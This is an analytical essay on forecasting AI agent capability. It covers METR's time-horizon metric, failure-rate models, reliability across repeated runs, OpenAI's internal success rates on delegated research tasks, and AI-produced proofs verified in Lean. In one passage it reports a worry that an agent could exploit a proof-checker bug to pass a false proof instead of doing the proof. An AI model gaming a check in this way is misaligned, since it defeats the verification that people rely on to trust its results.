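Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is probably because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answer. The work-week figure is therefore a poor guide to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

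### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at other success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

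P = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a long task were a series of many steps that all had to succeed and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake.

The horizon at any other success rate P is T50 × ln(P) / ln(0.5), where T50 is the horizon at 50%. The table below applies this formula to an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%. The last two columns show how long it would take for the horizon at each higher rate to reach 16 hours.

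| Success rate | Longest task | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

Someone who sees an agent complete a two-day task and concludes that it can be trusted with such tasks could therefore be years too early, even if the agent succeeds half the time. The delay depends heavily on the speed of progress. When Ord wrote, time horizons were doubling every seven months, which implied about two years for each additional nine of reliability. At the current pace, each one takes about a year.

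### How well the model fits

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The ratios METR has measured have mostly been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5, the model predicts 44 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 25 minutes, or 18% of the 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and only about one hour at 80%.

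Some of the difference may come from how METR fitted its curves. In March it corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted new curves to METR's data, and the slope for GPT-5 on the older tasks implies a ratio of 29%. On the newer tasks, however, the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten leading models. The constant-rate model probably overestimates the 80% horizon.

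Assuming a constant failure rate underestimates how often people succeed at very long tasks. People had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours. Their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord noticed this and suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant failure rate for AI agents as well. He now thought an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The evidence came from fitting Weibull curves, which have an extra parameter, the shape, that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. According to Zhao, the fits gave shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, shapes of 0.6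 to 0.9 imply an 80% horizon of 2.4 to 4.5 hours and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds to 9 minutes.

### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Zhao argues that these curves can't show what happens within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes during a task. It will succeed at 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 72% success rate at one hour would mean less than 4% at ten hours. The agent appears to become more reliable during a task because nearly all the ten-hour tasks it completes are from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

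Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes in a row should then match the curve for one success at tasks twice as long. If failures become less likely later in a task, the second hour is easier than the first, so two successes should correspond to one success at a task more than twice as long. If failures become more likely, two successes should correspond to one success at a task less than twice as long.

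Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the typical leading model, two successes corresponded to a task only 1.3 times as long in the older data and 1.4 times as long in the newer data, which suggests that the failure rate rises. No model showed a clear sign of a falling rate. But the result for the newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed, the evidence for a rising rate was no longer statistically significant for any of the ten leading models.

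The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task of the same kind continued for three more hours, but the longer task may be harder from the start. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs by ten models, provides some evidence for this. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of short tasks but 25% of very long ones.

*Beyond pass@1* concludes that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would succeed at 33.0% of long tasks, which are about four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. The average across all ten models doesn't support that conclusion. The models averaged 76.3% on short tasks, which would predict about 34% on long ones, but they averaged 50.5%. Making a separate prediction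 for each model would narrow this gap somewhat. On very long tasks they averaged 52.1%, slightly better than on long ones.

The choice of curve hardly matters for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both Ord's curve and METR's to results on mathematical programming problems, and the two curves gave very similar rankings. The choice matters much more for estimating how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

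### What a 50% success rate consists of

An agent could have a 50% success rate by having an even chance on every task or by always succeeding at half of them. METR says that agents fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's measured horizon at the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

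This greatly affects pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k trials. The table assumes that GPT-5 succeeds half the time at the tasks with mixed results.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5's pattern | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| Always succeeds at half the tasks, always fails at the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5 can succeed eight times in a row on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, which it would almost never do if it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The true figure is probably a little lower than a third, because METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six trials.

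Other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded in all its runs at a task or failed in all of them. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%.

Because of this, requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than it would if the same constant failure rate applied to every task. In that case, the task length at which an agent had an even chance of succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured this length in METR's data and found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on average. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding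 four times in a row at tasks of about 17 hours.

That is encouraging for a company with a few recurring jobs, because it can test each one. But someone who gives the agent a new task every day can't tell in advance which third that task belongs to.

The variation in difficulty also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It can mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. The second is shorter, because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss estimated that allowing for these differences in difficulty changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A buyer who doesn't control which tasks come up needs the shorter figure.

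### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR says it doesn't estimate time horizons at success rates above 80% because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure accurately how long people take to do them. Faulty tasks would also distort the results more at higher success rates.

The number of tasks needed is a serious obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon. It takes 299 clean runs to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and showing this for tasks of a given length would likewise take about 300 varied tasks of similar length. METR's whole set had only 228 before the November update. Errors in the tasks are an equally serious obstacle. If faulty scoring rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report that the agent had no 99% horizon.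 This is a realistic worry, because almost half the airline tasks in τ-bench turned out to contain errors.

METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been so alike. In the original data, the doubling times were 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. Ord's model could explain this similarity, because if each new generation of AI models halves the failure rate, the horizon doubles at every success rate.

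The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker at 99% than at 80%. The trends stay parallel only if the slope of the logistic curve stays the same, and a small change in slope has a much larger effect at high success rates. If the curve became flatter by a fifth, the 80% horizon would fall from a quarter of the 50% horizon to about a sixth, while the 99% horizon would fall from about 1/100 of the 50% horizon to less than 1/300. METR might barely notice the change at 80%, but a company that needs 99% reliability would have to wait longer.

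Even if the trends are parallel, nobody knows how far apart they are. These are GPT-5's horizons under Ord's model and under a logistic curve through METR's original two estimates.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

The two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of four. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about seven months of progress, which is tolerable for a rough forecast. But nobody has tested either curve at 99%, and an agent might fail 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to task length, such as misreading an instruction. It would then have no 99% horizon, no matter how long its 50% horizon became.

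### How much to trust the trend

The estimates for single models are uncertain. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both revisions made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

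Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who attempted a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

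At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by only a little over four months. Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% shifts it by 22 months in Ord's model, so choosing the right success rate matters more than measuring human times precisely.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the horizons of the strongest models too low and change the doubling time.

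Nguyen and Fithian question whether a doubling of the time horizon always means the same amount of progress. They find that, for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects estimates for models from the GPT-4 era, and for the strongest models their method gives nearly the same results as METR's. They also calculated a general measure of ability that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, it followed METR's chart almost exactly, so the chart seems to track real progress, even if its units are uneven.

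But there could be another flat stretch among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond METR's old range, which ended at about 30 hours, should keep getting harder for AI at the same rate. The November update extends into this longer range. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if a two-week task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a one-week task, or stall while the models keep improving if it is far more difficult.

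### Cotra's forecast

A forecaster who knows about all these problems may be too quick to expect slower progress than METR's chart implies. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a prediction in January 2026 that turned out to be too cautious. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours.

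Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She found the results on individual tasks more convincing. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

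Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of the 19 tasks, though a company that wanted to film it completing a day's work could have chosen from 14. Both numbers were high for February 2026, and a forecaster who dismissed the 14 because only four were reliable would have missed how quickly agents were improving.

Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026. The work-week horizon reported in November is well above her first forecast but far below her second. The comparison isn't exact, because METR has changed its tasks since then and may not have measured the newest models. So far, she seems to have been right to raise her forecast, but she may have raised it too much.

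Cotra also doubts that the horizon will remain a useful measure once it reaches several weeks. Teams routinely divide projects of several months into smaller pieces, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could divide projects this way, an agent that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months.

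In Ord's model, dividing a project into pieces doesn't make an agent more likely to complete it. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each 40-hour piece, so it would complete a project of ten such pieces about once in a thousand attempts. If each piece had a good test, however, as in Anthropic's compiler project, the agent could retry the pieces it got wrong, and would need two attempts at each on average. Even a 50% horizon may therefore understate what agents can do on projects that can be checked this way. For other projects, a forecaster should use the horizon at the success rate the work requires.

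## Research work inside AI companies compared with benchmark forecasts

METR picks its own tasks, so an AI company can't steer its agent toward the easy ones. But these are still test tasks, and most come with complete instructions and software to score the result. The best evidence about ordinary work comes from AI companies, whose researchers now give agents jobs that would take a person hours. OpenAI and Google published data on such work in the fall of 2026. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on very short tasks, while forecasts based on METR's chart implied they would do so on tasks dozens of times longer.

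### OpenAI's record of delegated work

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI measured how coding agents were changing its research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the agents' success rates on tasks that researchers delegated, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it without anyone stepping in.

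| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had described its method on September 6 in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*. The tasks were those that members of the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, had given coding agents. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success rates left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the exclusions probably make the agents look more reliable than they are, because they remove work that is hard to check.

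However, the November figures are strict because they count only tasks that agents completed alone. OpenAI wrote in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, agents completed about 70% of such tasks when people could step in, twice the share they completed alone. Both figures matter to an employer, but only the lower one measures unsupervised work.

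Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If OpenAI had filmed an agent monitoring a training run, a viewer who expected similar results on inference code would have overestimated the success rate by a factor of three. These rates are averages over many different jobs, each of which came up once, so they can't show how often an agent would succeed if it repeated the same job.

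Researchers still used agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%.

### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's report, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the company's data with the forecasts. Ramez Naam is a futurist and science fiction writer known for early predictions of cheap solar power. His September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) had already questioned whether AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace.

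Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because software has to score them, while real work is messier. He also uses figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model and its evaluation. He finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. The ratios for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, are 111 and 114.

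Few models have both a METR measurement and internal data, so Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on more than 40 benchmarks, into METR time horizons. For the best model available on September 1, this gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by each of these ratios gives the companies' internal horizons. Multiplying those horizons by his other ratios gives the rest of the table, assuming he used the same internal horizons throughout.

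| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Converted from benchmarks, for the company's models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| In *AI 2027* | 22 hours | 17 hours |
| Converted from benchmarks, for the best model anywhere | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

Naam's twelve-minute estimate is roughly what OpenAI's success rates imply, even though the agents complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. If 46% is the success rate at 2.8 hours and 35% the rate at 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, a logistic curve like METR's through those points reaches 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. This is a long extrapolation, since 16 minutes is far below either range, and data on shorter tasks would give a better estimate. Still, it suggests that Naam's result doesn't come from an unusual choice of method.

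The same curve gives a success rate of 17% for tasks of 24 hours, or three working days. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement and the low rate can both be right, because the definition allows human help and doesn't set a minimum success rate. But someone who read only the announcement would probably have expected a much higher success rate.

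### How fast the workplace horizon is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures for March and October also suggest a widening gap, but only for the 80% horizon.

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated work | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
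| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

(These horizons come from the same simple curve, so the 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row.)

The time horizon at 50% success on OpenAI's own work has been growing only somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months, but the horizon at 80% success has barely grown. This could happen if agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission or a request that only the researcher's colleagues would understand.

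For a forecast, the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If OpenAI's 80% horizon started doubling every 3.6 months, it would take 18 months to reach the level that the benchmarks imply for today's models. At a doubling time of five months it would take about two years, and at 19 months nearly eight years. Seven months of data is too little to determine which doubling time is right, particularly when the mix of tasks was changing.

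### Objections to the comparison

Naam's post has an addendum on three objections: that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, that ECI may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

Impossible tasks complicate the 80% figure. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get a result that the data don't support. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%. Counting only the possible tasks would then raise OpenAI's October rates to 57.5% and 43.75%, and the 80% horizon on the curve would rise from 16 minutes to 44. The ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore account for more than half of the ratio, but they would have to make up an improbably large share of the tasks to account for all of it.

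Errors in the estimates of human time have a similar effect. If a five-hour job is estimated at half an hour and the agent fails, that counts as a failure on a short task. Enough of these errors flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, even if the agent is no worse. The two horizons may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, so if OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the code, a job that METR would count as three hours might count as one hour at OpenAI.

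The objection about ECI applies mainly to Naam's largest ratios. His conversion gives the best model in September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the rough estimate for recent models based on METR's November results is 8 hours. The conversion seems to overestimate the strongest model's horizon by a factor of about three. It gives between 6 and 7 hours for the models that OpenAI and Google used, which is much closer to the METR-based estimate. Dividing that 8-hour estimate by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 40, so the gap is about as large as Naam's 33 even without ECI.

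Anthropic may well be ahead of OpenAI, but its lead, however large, can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's agents with what benchmarks predict for OpenAI's own models. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of its progress. Those are good reasons for Anthropic to publish more, but they don't show that its agents are no better than OpenAI's.

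Researchers also change what they delegate as agents improve. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2026. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. OpenAI's success rates adjust for longer tasks by grouping tasks by length. But tasks of the same length may also have become harder, with vaguer instructions or less familiar code. If so, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

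A researcher also has little reason to delegate only the tasks an agent is likely to complete. If it takes ten minutes to describe a three-hour job and check the result, delegating it saves time on average whenever the agent succeeds more than about 6% of the time (ignoring the cost of computing). As agents become cheaper and easier to instruct, people will try them on more tasks that are likely to fail, and the average success rate could stay flat or fall while agents do more and more useful work. The success rate could also rise faster than the agents improve because, as The Rundown AI notes, part of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. It's hard to say which effect is larger. To find out, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of old requests, in effect turning its researchers' work into a benchmark.

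After these corrections, the gap at 80% success is probably around tenfold, though it could be considerably larger or smaller. This would probably not surprise METR, which has long warned that agents do worse on messy tasks. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it.

### AI 2027 as a forecast under test

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes how AI agents could take over AI research and then surpass human abilities within a few years. It projected that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take less time than the last, a prediction outsiders could soon check.

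The scenario's early predictions were too fast. In a discussion that tdo started in 2025, one commenter noted that the scenario's curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Another pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 80.9% in November, and METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about one hour.

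Naam's ratios for *AI 2027* combine this error with a larger one. The scenario is off by a factor of 111 for OpenAI, but a factor of 33 comes from the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work. The scenario's horizon is about 3.4 times what benchmarks imply for OpenAI's models and 2.8 times what they imply for Google's. At the current pace of progress, those differences amount to five or six months. *AI 2027* therefore forecast benchmark results fairly well. It would mislead a reader far more about how much research an agent can reliably do by itself, because METR's horizon never measured that.

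The *AI 2027* team has since become more confident. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Lifland and colleagues calculate, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

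The same scenario therefore seems to predict too much progress on time horizons and too little acceleration of research. Both could be true, because agents that fail half the time can still speed up a laboratory if its staff are good at noticing failures and trying again. Anthropic's compiler project used tests to do this. But replacing the staff would require agents that don't need anyone to notice their failures, and OpenAI's 80% horizon is a better guide to how close agents are to that than the laboratory's overall speed.

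METR's assessment is also less certain than the forecast built on it. The Rundown AI reports a measured speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It notes that METR measured this on clearly defined tasks and had no controlled experiment to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but now doubts them, and thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. He adds that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research and is not evidence about whether automated researchers would quickly match human experts in every other field.

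Google is more cautious. According to FutureSearch, Google states in the Gemini 4 Argon model card that the model has reached neither of the company's two critical capability levels for machine-learning research, one for automating the research and one for accelerating it.

### Research questions with no known answer

OpenAI's data mostly cover well-defined research tasks, such as fixing code or checking an experiment. A forecast that AI will soon automate research as a whole also depends on whether agents can find good ideas and test them. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

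In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents using what they call shadow evaluations. They took two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

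The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, without human help. A video of that work would have looked impressive. But the agents made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may judge a different one harshly. The result is easier to believe because METR found something similar in November, when its staff judged that none of the new AI tests designed by agents were useful.

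A companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains why many forecasters expected more. Over the previous year, many evaluations had shown agents making progress on research tasks, but nearly always on tasks where success was easy to verify. Most of the engineering in the two shadow evaluations was also easy to verify, and the agents did it well. Success was harder to verify when the work involved choosing which experiment to run or recognizing that a finding was uninteresting.

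Kirgis and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and there have been signs of change since then. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, which The Rundown AI summarizes, researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in ideas. Insiders picked these examples after the ideas had worked, with no count of the ideas that failed, and the same interviewees complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop". But a forecaster who relied only on the shadow evaluations would have missed these signs of change.

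## When one success is enough: proofs and simulated cyberattacks

Agents have done badly at research questions whose answers are hard to judge. But in October 2026, AI models settled a famous question in computer science with proofs that a computer can check, so people can trust the result without knowing how many attempts failed. Anyone who discounts such a success because the agent usually fails will underestimate what AI can do. The same is true of some cyberattacks, because a criminal can fail nineteen times and still break into a company on the twentieth try.

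### When checking can replace reliability

An agent that is right once in a hundred attempts is useless to someone who has to act on every answer, but it is useful, though slow, to someone who can easily check whether an answer is right. That person can rerun the agent until an answer passes the check, which takes 100 attempts on average, and discard the failures. Pass@k is then the right measure of the agent, with k set to the number of attempts the person can run.

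Attempts can be very cheap. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved one difficult security challenge in under 11 minutes for $1.73. At that price per attempt, a solution would cost $173 on average even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded.

The check also has to be reliable. Suppose an agent is right with probability s on each attempt, and the check passes every right answer but also passes a wrong one with probability f. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that this answer is right is

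s / (s + (1 − s) f)

If an agent is right once in a thousand attempts and a check passes 1% of its wrong answers, about 91% of the answers that pass will be wrong. If the check passes only one wrong answer in a million, 99.9% of the answers that pass will be right. Checks on mathematical proofs come close to this level of reliability, but tests for ordinary software usually don't.

Failed attempts must also do little harm. A rejected proof costs only computing time, unlike a refund sent to the wrong person.

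### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The question AI models settled in October is about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains it with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Engineers can turn many practical problems, such as chip design and scheduling, into 3-SAT puzzles.

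Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers had found shortcuts that avoid trying every setting, but these still took exponentially more time as switches were added. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no shortcut could avoid this growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on puzzles with n switches. Other researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many more problems are hard.

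OpenAI announced on October 26, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Its model had found a method that, apart from a much smaller factor, takes at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, however small. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that two other researchers soon posted proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible bound.

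The result has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting, as the crudest approach does, on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle on which the method saves time. Fortnow adds that the result brings nothing new for other hard problems, such as the Traveling Salesman, and that problems which looked hard because of the hypothesis may still be hard. The refutation is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but a forecaster shouldn't expect it to speed up chip design.

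### How a computer checks the proof

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that a small program called the kernel must approve every Lean proof. The kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of Lean's logic, regardless of how convincing the proof sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

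The kernel could contain a bug, so Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to. He has since created a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

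No checker can confirm that a proof is about the theorem its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is a bigger risk, because Lean will accept its proof.

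This risk is real. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on October 6, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Szeider compared the Lean statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the intended result and found it correct. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

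Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, but it isn't always easy. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some theorem statements also depend on thousands of lines of definitions, which an expert has to read to know exactly what the proof establishes.

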